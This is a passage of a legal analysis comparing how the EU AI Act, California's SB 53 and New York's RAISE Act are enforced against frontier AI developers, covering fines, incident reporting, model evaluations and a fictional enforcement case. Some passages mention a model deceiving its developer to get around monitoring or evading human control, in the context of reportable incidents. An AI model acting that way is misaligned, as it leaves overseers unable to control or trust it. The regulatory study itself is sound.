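# Enforcement bodies and penalties for frontier AI obligations in the EU, California and New York

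## The three laws, the companies they bind and the dates they apply

The EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) each require developers of the most capable AI models to write a safety framework, assess the risk of severe harm and report serious incidents to a public authority. These duties are similar enough that one compliance team could do much of the work for all three laws, but enforcement and penalties differ much more. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California and New York, the attorney general has to sue to obtain a penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, and in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

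The EU uses administrative fines, which an authority imposes by its own decision and the company can then challenge in court. California and New York use civil penalties, which a court orders the company to pay to the state after a public enforcer has sued and won.

### Which companies fall under each law

*Article 51*, in the Future of Life Institute's annotated online edition of the AI Act, defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many different downstream systems. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping that have not yet been put on the market. Every provider of a GPAI model must keep documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according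 to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

The heavier duties, those comparable to the state laws, fall only on providers of GPAI models with systemic risk. A model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), as summarised on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A provider can contest the presumption by showing, from what the model can actually do, that it poses no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

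Estimates of how many companies this covers vary. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) spoke of a handful. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed 5 to 15 providers. They warned, in the statement that opens the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models in the class, and Jackson (2025), in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, added Meta's Llama. Elon Musk's xAI has signed the chapter of the code that concerns only such models, so it presumably considers itself covered.

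The California and New York laws apply to developers, and their compute threshold is ten times the EU's. SB 53, whose text AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or has begun to, so the law can cover a company before it releases anything. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above 500 million dollars in the preceding calendar year. New York's definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), match these almost word for word.

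Most of the state duties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. A well-funded laboratory with enormous computing power but little revenue would have to produce a basic report on each model and report incidents, but it would not have to write a frontier AI framework. The AI Act has no equivalent threshold for systemic-risk models, although the EU code allows small and medium-sized companies to comply in simpler ways.

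The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register in New York. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon easily pass the revenue test, so whether they are covered depends on how much compute went into their largest models, which outsiders often have to estimate. New York must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed. California has no registration, so a company there works out for itself whether SB 53 covers it.

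The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no express territorial limit and so may reach developers outside California, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. This difference probably matters little for a model on general release. New York, unlike California, also exempts accredited colleges and universities doing academic research.

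### The duties side by side

Both state laws center on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading the control of its developer or user. The EU's concept of systemic risk includes these dangers as well as harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

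The table's EU column follows the Code of Practice, the voluntary document that turns the Act's general duties into specific steps. OES is California's Office of Emergency Services. DIGIT is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, which New York has set up inside its Department of Financial Services (DFS).

| Duty | EU (AI Act, through the Code of Practice) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
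|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Safety and Security Framework, to the AI Office; public summary only where systemic risk makes it necessary | Frontier AI framework on the developer's website, with a yearly review (large developers) | As in California |
| Model report | Model Report, to the AI Office; public summary on the same condition | Transparency report on the website, no later than deployment; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | As in California |
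| Risk assessment | Full assessment before the model goes on the market, lighter evaluations throughout its life; results to the AI Office | Summary of risks from internal use, to OES, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets (large developers) | The same summary, to DIGIT, every three months or on another schedule that DIGIT accepts (large developers) |
| Incident report | To the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | To OES, within 15 days of discovery | To DIGIT, within 72 hours |
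| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | To a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours | As in California |
| Registration | Notice to the Commission under Article 52 | None | Disclosure statement to DIGIT, at least every two years (large developers) |

In California and New York, the framework and the model report in the first two rows are public documents, subject to redactions for trade secrets and security, so anyone can compare a company's conduct with them. In the EU, the full versions go to the regulator, and the public sees at most a summary. Both states keep incident reports out of public view by exempting them from their public-records laws. OES must publish anonymised totals every year from 1 January 2027, and DIGIT from 1 January 2028.

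The frameworks that the two states require cover the same ten topics, but New York's wording is a little stricter, although Morrison Foerster treats the frameworks as identical. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, whereas the New York State Senate's *Section 1421* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York is also stricter about the schedule for quarterly summaries. A Californian developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing OES in writing, but in New York the state's office has to agree to the change, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). Current DFS guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review.

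The incident reporting deadlines are hard to compare by length alone because they run from different moments. California's deadline runs from discovery of the incident. New York's runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The EU code's runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. The first EU report can be incomplete, followed by updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

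The laws also differ on what counts as an incident. If thieves copy the weights of a frontier model (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) and nobody is physically harmed, the theft is a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code of Practice, and the company should report it to the AI Office within five days. Under the state laws, theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so this theft is probably not reportable unless it leads to a catastrophe. Conversely, if a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, the deception is reportable in both states if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even when no harm follows. The Code's list of deadlines does not include such harmless deception. A company that applied the shortest deadline everywhere would still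 need to check each event against two definitions.

### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice dates from 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drew it up with input from companies and civil society. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all GPAI providers, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of systemic-risk models.

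About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code of Practice, Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and France's Mistral AI. It listed xAI separately because xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. According to TechInformed, xAI criticised the rest of the Code for "overreach", and the first list included no Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, were also missing from the September 2026 list.

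Meta refused outright to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and included measures "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

Meta's refusal to sign the Code does not exempt it from the Act. The obligations in Articles 53 and 55 bind signatories and non-signatories alike, and signing affects how a company demonstrates that it meets them. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. The Commission offers signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than they would get by other routes. A company that does not sign has to show compliance by other adequate means, as xAI must for transparency and copyright. Mondaq's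 *The AI Act Code Of Practice* points out that following the Code does not by itself guarantee compliance. Signing may also lead to more lenient enforcement, as Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported an expectation that signatories would face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a duty that the European Commission (2025) restated in draft guidance on incidents. Providers must report without undue delay, but the Act sets no number of days for GPAI providers. The deadlines of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days come from the Code. Meta must therefore report incidents but is not bound by those deadlines, and it would have to defend whatever timing it chose.

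### When the duties begin

The EU duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of GPAI models that reached the market on or after that date. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to an alert the law firm WSGR published on 3 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change the GPAI dates.

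Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This two-year extension covers all three models that the drafting chairs picked as typical of the systemic-risk class, because all three were on the EU market when the chairs wrote in July 2025. Newer models do not get the extension, and companies replace their flagship models quickly enough that it should matter less well before it expires.

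In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its duties have applied since 1 January 2026. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendments aligned the act's coverage thresholds with California's. Hochul had presented the law from the start as building on California's to create a "unified benchmark", according to the announcement in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*.

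Large frontier developers operating in New York must register by 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect and their other duties begin. Hochul announced on 21 September 2026 that registration would open in November, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), and the state has since launched the portal.

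## How the European Commission investigates and fines model providers

The European Commission investigates a model provider, decides whether it has broken the AI Act and sets the fine. A court becomes involved only if the provider sues. EU competition law has worked this way for decades, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, works the same way.

The Commission's powers over GPAI models come from Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101 of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission adopts implementing regulations, after a vote by a committee of member states, to work out the details of laws passed by the European Parliament and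 the Council. An implementing regulation may not add powers to its parent law, but this one arguably does so by letting the Commission order interim measures. It also refers to periodic penalty payments that the AI Act never properly sets up.

### The AI Office, the Commission and the national authorities

The Commission has exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules for GPAI models, and it must entrust the work to the AI Office, according to the text on activeMind.legal's *Article 88* page. The office is part of the Commission's own administration, as Steptoe's *The EU AI Office Is Established* explains. The Act's references to the office count as references to the Commission, under a definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Supervision, investigation, enforcement and monitoring*. In practice, AI Office staff monitor companies, talk to them and test their models, and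 the Commission takes the binding decisions. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sometimes writes as if the office itself could impose fines, which is convenient shorthand. A company that wants to challenge a decision sues the Commission.

National authorities have no power over GPAI models themselves, but they supervise most of the AI systems that other companies build on them. If a software company builds a recruitment tool on one of OpenAI's models, a national authority checks the tool and the Commission checks the model. If the authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, the AI Office has to provide that information, according to the Future of Life Institute. The authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers over the model.

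The AI Office supervises both the model and the system when the same company makes both, as with ChatGPT. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms and search engines (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

The Commission has stronger powers to inspect and question providers of AI systems than providers of models. Orrick (2024) pointed out that the Act, unlike the DSA, gave the Commission no direct power to interview a model provider's staff or inspect its premises. The AI Omnibus has since added such a power for AI systems. Officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff (Future of Life Institute, *Article 75a*). They could visit OpenAI's European offices over a suspected breach involving ChatGPT, but not over one involving only the underlying model. The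 Commission may use information from such a visit only for the purposes of the AI Act, but these include enforcing the rules for models, so it could probably use what it found in a case about the model too.

### How a case begins

Much of the contact between the AI Office and providers is informal. The office holds what it calls technical compliance dialogues. In an online answer about the start of enforcement, the European Commission described these dialogues as its first tool of choice and said it might use its formal powers where they were not sufficient.

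The AI Office also monitors whether providers comply with the Act and follow any code of practice they have signed, under RGPD's *Article 89*. For companies that have signed the Code of Practice, the Commission has said it will focus on whether they follow it. Companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information, according to Christoph.

Two groups outside the Commission can bring it a case. A company that builds an AI system on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider, using the form on the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) page. The scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office, can send a "qualified alert".

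Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. A simple majority of the panel's members must support it, which means at least 31 experts if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to start a formal step or close the matter, according to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). This is one of very few deadlines in this area that bind the Commission rather than the company.

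### Requests for information

The Commission can use a request for information (RFI) to demand the documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep and anything else it needs to judge whether the provider complies. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, an RFI must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Act sets no minimum time for the reply. A provider's lawyers can answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

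Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first RFIs, from August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because "simple" has a technical meaning elsewhere in the Act. When the AI Office supervises an AI system, Article 75a lets it ask for information either by simple request or by decision. A company does not have to answer a simple request, and the office must tell it so, but a company that does answer risks a fine for incorrect or misleading information. When the office asks by decision, it must mention the company's right to have the Court of Justice review the request.

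Article 91, which governs models, makes no such distinction. It obliges the provider to supply the information, and the European Commission's *Article 101* page lists failure to comply with a request as a ground for a fine. Mondaq describes requests for information as legally binding for model providers, which seems right whatever title the Commission puts on the letter. But the Commission can only fine intentional or negligent conduct, and a provider that ignored a "simple" request could argue that it reasonably took the request to be voluntary, since that is what "simple" means elsewhere in the same law.

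Whether an RFI is binding or voluntary also affects when a provider can go to court. Companies can ask the EU courts to annul only acts that have binding legal effects. If an RFI is binding, the provider should be able to challenge it at once. If it is voluntary, the provider cannot challenge it, but the Commission also cannot fine the provider for not responding. The Commission would have difficulty arguing in court that an RFI was voluntary while also treating it as binding in order to impose a fine.

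Under Article 101, the 3% ceiling also applies to model providers that fail to comply with requests for information or access. Christoph gives a lower maximum for these failures, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 has no such tier for model providers.

### Testing the model

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It can do so if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate the systemic risks of a model in the systemic-risk class, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board but does not need the Board's agreement.

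The Commission then adopts a decision that requests access and specifies the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. The Act itself mentions only application programming interfaces (APIs, the connections through which customers' software uses a model), "further appropriate technical means and tools" and source code. The European Commission's implementing regulation goes into much more detail. The access can include:

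- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- internal access, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the evaluators interact with the model.

The Commission can request any access that is appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, and the regulation mentions employee access only as an example. If employees can use a version of the model without its usual safeguards, the Commission could presumably request that version to find out what the model can do when nothing makes it refuse. The provider may not impose technical restrictions that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and capacity so that a provider cannot formally grant access to a model that is too slow to test properly.

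The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions could train its model to pass them, so the Commission could not reuse them. But a provider without logs will find it harder to show that the evaluators made a mistake. The regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own record of the tests for the provider to check later, although the provider can see any document that the Commission relies on in its preliminary findings.

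The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, choosing them through an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether the expert has had a contract with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and keep what they learn confidential. These rules may be hard to apply because, as Christoph notes, few people outside the companies are qualified to assess frontier models, and many of them have probably worked for a provider.

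In September 2026, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on what providers tell it, and that it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this.

### Commitments, mitigation and withdrawal

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

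The provision that lets the Commission order a provider to comply covers Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright, cooperation with the authorities and the appointment of a representative in the EU. It does not mention Article 55, which contains the duties specific to systemic-risk models, such as incident reporting and cybersecurity. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". That power suits dangerous capabilities that tests can reveal, but it is less useful against a provider that fails to report incidents, because testing the model might reveal nothing. The Commission could fine that provider directly or perhaps rely on the provider's general duty to cooperate under Article 53.

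The harshest measures have the fewest conditions. The Act requires only that an order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model be "necessary and appropriate". It does not expressly require an evaluation or a proven breach. Christoph describes the Commission's powers as designed to escalate in sequence, and the Commission will probably use them that way, because a court would ask why a milder measure was not enough. But the Act makes the sequence compulsory only in places. On the Future of Life Institute's reading, the Commission could also fine a provider for breaking the rules without first ordering it to do anything.

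*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. How a recall would work depends on how the model is distributed. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch off access for EU customers. If a company has published its model's weights, it can stop distributing them but cannot get back the copies others have downloaded. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, so it offers little help with this problem. Article 93 also does not let the Commission itself block a model. If a provider refuses to withdraw one, the Act's remedy is a fine.

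The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it sends an RFI, requests access or requests a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to the commitments procedure in competition law, where a company promises to change its behaviour and the Commission closes the case without finding a breach. This could suit both sides, since the provider avoids a finding against it and the Commission gets its safeguards without years of litigation. The Commission can reopen proceedings if the provider breaks its commitments, if the measures do not work, or if the provider gave incomplete or misleading information.

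### From the first request to a fine: an invented case

Larkfield, a fictional American company, releases a systemic-risk model in the EU in October 2026. The table shows what happens to it in a case where almost everything goes wrong.

| Date | What happens | How Larkfield can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The Commission requests the model's risk assessment and the results of its cybersecurity tests within four weeks | Ask for more time before the deadline, giving reasons; challenge the RFI in court if it is binding |
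| February 2027 | Larkfield answers but leaves out two failed tests | The incomplete answer is already a ground for a fine |
| April 2027 | The Commission, still short of information, demands access to the weights and names two outside experts | Object to an expert's independence; ask the EU courts to annul the decision |
| July 2027 | The evaluation raises serious concern about cyberattacks, and a structured dialogue begins | Offer commitments that might end the case |
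| September 2027 | The Commission rejects the offer as too weak and orders new safeguards | Comment before the order, unless the matter is urgent; sue afterwards |
| November 2027 | Larkfield has not added the safeguards, and the Commission opens proceedings and sends its preliminary findings | See the file and reply in writing |
| March 2028 | The Commission fines Larkfield | Ask the EU courts to cancel or reduce the fine |

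Larkfield's objection to an expert would not be enough by itself to remove the expert. The Commission may dismiss the expert only if there is clear proof of a lack of independence, a serious new doubt about it or a failure to protect confidential information. The regulation does not oblige the Commission to pause the evaluation in the meantime. A lawsuit does not automatically pause it either, so Larkfield would also have to ask the court to suspend the decision. If it refused access while it waited, it would risk a fine.

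The provider's right to comment before the September order comes from EU product-safety law. A recital quoted by Springlex (2024) extends that law's procedural rights to model providers where the AI Act gives them less protection. Orrick notes an exception for emergencies.

The preliminary findings are the Commission's provisional case against the company, and the Commission cannot fine the company without sending them. It must give Larkfield at least 21 days to reply. The draft regulation published in March 2026 proposed a minimum of 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The reply can be no longer than 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, not counting annexes that contain only evidence. Larkfield can ask for an extension, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The regulation provides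 for written observations and does not mention an oral hearing.

Larkfield cannot see the Commission's file until it receives the findings. It then gets every document mentioned in them, with other parties' business secrets redacted. Only a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by Larkfield can see the rest of the file without redactions, and in exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them. They may not show the documents to the company, so Larkfield's engineers, who know the model best, might never see some of the technical evidence. The outside team has one week to request a version that the company can read. No one on Larkfield's side can see internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel.

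The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the conduct or, if the breach continues, within five years of its end. Any investigative step, even an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years. The maximum is ten years, or longer if a court case about the Commission's decision is pending. For the incomplete answer of February 2027, the Commission would have until February 2032 if it did nothing more, and at most until February 2037 if it kept restarting the period and nobody went to court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and this period can also restart.

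When Larkfield sues over the fine, the Court of Justice of the European Union has "unlimited jurisdiction", which means it can reassess the amount and cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Suing could therefore leave Larkfield with a larger fine. This jurisdiction under Article 101 covers only decisions that fix a fine. If Larkfield challenges the September order, the Court can annul it if it is unlawful but cannot replace it with an order of its own. For a company mainly worried about access to the European market, this weaker review may matter more than the Court's power to change a fine.

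### Can the Commission order interim measures?

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also make a "prima facie" finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that a breach looks likely at first sight.

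It is doubtful whether an implementing regulation can give the Commission the power to order interim measures. The AI Act authorises the Commission to lay down detailed arrangements for evaluations and "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. An order that takes a product off the market is hard to describe as either. Parliament and the Council wrote interim measures into the DSA itself, for use in proceedings already under way and for a specified period. The AI Act contains no such article. The implementing regulation sets no maximum duration for the measures, and its recitals do not explain where the power comes from.

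The Commission can reasonably answer that interim measures are a faster way of using a power it already has, with a likely breach as an extra condition. Article 93 allows it to have a model restricted or withdrawn without first proving a breach or finishing an evaluation. The Commission can also cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice accepted that it could order interim measures in competition cases even though the regulation then in force did not mention them. The Court limited this to urgent, temporary measures, with procedural safeguards for the company.

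The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a measure requested under Article 93, but Article 101, which lists the grounds for a fine, does not mention interim measures under the implementing regulation. If these are a separate power, ignoring them is not in itself a listed ground for a fine, and the Commission would have to prove some other breach of the Act. If they are Article 93 measures, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them, but the implementing regulation adds very little. The safest course for the Commission would be to base an urgent order on Article 93 itself, limit it in time and hear the company as soon as possible. Such an order would probably survive in court, while one that relied on Article 5(3) alone would be much more vulnerable.

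The power was already in the March 2026 draft, and the committee of member states supported the final text. This suggests that governments were comfortable with the power, but their support cannot create a legal basis if none exists. A provider could argue that the power lacks a legal basis when it challenges an actual order.

### The references to periodic penalty payments

A periodic penalty payment is a sum a company owes for each day it continues to disobey. It pressures the company to act, whereas a fine punishes past violations. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can charge a platform up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

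Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalty payments only once, where it lists what the Commission must consider "in fixing the amount of the fine or periodic penalty payment". The sentence that grants the power to punish mentions only fines, as does the provision on the Court of Justice's unlimited jurisdiction. The implementing regulation repeats the phrase in its rules on limitation periods. The Swedish text of that regulation has the equivalent term, so the English wording is not a translation error.

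The drafters most likely borrowed the wording from the DSA or a similar law and left out the article that gave it meaning. There is only a weak argument that the phrase implies a power to impose daily payments because it would otherwise have no purpose. The Act does not specify which conduct would lead to daily payments, how high they could be or when they would stop, and a court is unlikely to let the Commission set all these terms itself. The implementing regulation cannot fill the gap, for the same reason that it probably cannot create a separate power to order interim measures.

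The Commission cannot fine a provider at a fixed daily rate until it complies. This matters most when a provider refuses to hand over documents or give access to its model. The Commission has to prepare preliminary findings, wait at least 21 days for a reply and then impose a fine that takes into account, among other factors, how long the refusal lasted. If the provider still refuses, the Commission would probably have to repeat the procedure.

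## How the attorneys general of California and New York enforce their laws

In California and New York, voters elect the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, separately from the governor. The attorney general must normally prove in court that a frontier developer broke the law before the developer owes anything. In a civil case, this usually means showing that the violation more likely than not took place.

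Developers send their reports to OES and DIGIT, which are part of the governors' administrations, and not to the attorneys general. Those offices cannot sue over the incident reports they read, so the attorneys general depend on them to pass the reports on, or on some other source. The Commission, by contrast, can both read a provider's report and open a case based on it.

### California's Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services

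SB 53's penalty provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, makes a large frontier developer liable for a civil penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own frontier AI framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for that penalty, even though district attorneys and city attorneys bring many of California's consumer protection cases.

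OES collects and reviews information. It must review every incident report from a developer and may review reports from the public. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its only rule-making power is to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting in place of California's own rules, if the federal requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses the federal standard and fails to meet it violates SB 53. The Attorney General could therefore sue in state court over a failure to follow federal guidance that was voluntary when the federal government issued it.

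OES may share incident reports with "appropriate state agencies", which presumably include the Attorney General's department, but it does not have to. The Attorney General may find it harder to get the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, because the provision on sharing does not mention them and OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. An Attorney General who suspects that a summary was misleading might therefore have to demand a copy from the developer.

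Employees are the more promising source. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report, and they can use the state's existing whistleblower hotline. Their employer may not retaliate or enforce a contract that forbids such disclosures. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the governor and the legislature an anonymised yearly report on these employees' disclosures.

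The protection matters most for violations that outsiders cannot see. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework, but only insiders are likely to know if the company skipped a test it promised in that framework. Most of a company's staff do not work on safety incidents, so this protection does not cover them, but California's general whistleblower law still does if they report a violation.

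SB 53 gives state officials no access to models and no power to audit developers or have a model restricted or withdrawn. It provides for injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something) only in lawsuits by employees over retaliation. If the Attorney General wins a case under section 22757.15, the developer pays a penalty but can keep its model on the market.

### What the two auditing laws of September 2026 change

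In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. Neither gives the state a right to audit a frontier developer.

SB 813 creates "independent verification organizations", auditors whom California's Government Operations Agency recognises as expert in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page, the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria, so the first auditor may not appear until well after that. Developers can pay these organisations at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Each organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and conflicts of interest, but does not have to report what it found at any particular company.

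The law expressly does not require developers to hire one of these auditors or undergo an audit before developing, deploying or operating a model. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill on behalf of its author, called it a voluntary framework. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that met the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. According to the legislative summary on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) page, the same agency must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out "covered" AI audits. SB 813 uses the same term for audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The agency can investigate an auditor's misconduct, remove the auditor from the register and refer the matter to the Attorney General, but the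 bill gives the Attorney General no new cases against developers.

The two laws could still help indirectly. A frontier AI framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. If a company writes that a registered auditor will review its safeguards before each release and then releases a model without that review, the Attorney General can sue it under SB 53 for breaking its own framework. Such a promise is much easier to check than a promise to take "appropriate" measures, so companies may word their frameworks more cautiously.

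### New York's attorney general and DIGIT

New York's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer on the same four grounds as California's, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have given the office much more information and another rule to enforce. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), developers would have had to report safety incidents directly to the attorney general, who could also have read their safety protocols without redactions. That version also prohibited a developer from releasing a model that it had itself found to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

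Governor Hochul's amendments sent the reports to the Department of Financial Services and dropped the ban on unsafe releases. Lawmakers had already removed whistleblower protections and mandatory outside audits with yearly reports to the attorney general. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, thought that New York's labour law already covered most of the conduct in the whistleblower section. He may be right about retaliation, but unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act does not single out the attorney general as a recipient of safety disclosures.

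DIGIT can pass on more than OES can. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the sharing of both incident reports and summaries of internal risks. DIGIT "shall consider" sending them to the attorney general "as appropriate", but it may decide not to.

DIGIT also has powers that OES lacks. It registers large frontier developers, publishes a list of them and divides the cost of running the scheme among them. From 2028 its yearly report can recommend changes to the act. Under section 1429 it can make rules to implement the act, including new reporting or publication requirements that cover, for example, information after a critical safety incident and copies of frontier AI frameworks.

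These rules could widen what the attorney general can sue over. Section 1427 penalises a large developer that fails to publish or transmit a document "required to be published or transmitted under this article". If DIGIT required a detailed follow-up report after each incident, the attorney general could probably sue a developer that failed to submit one. The wording more naturally includes documents that DIGIT requires under the article, although the developer could argue that the penalty covers only documents that the legislature itself listed. California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to get the same result.

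### Is New York's registration requirement a licence?

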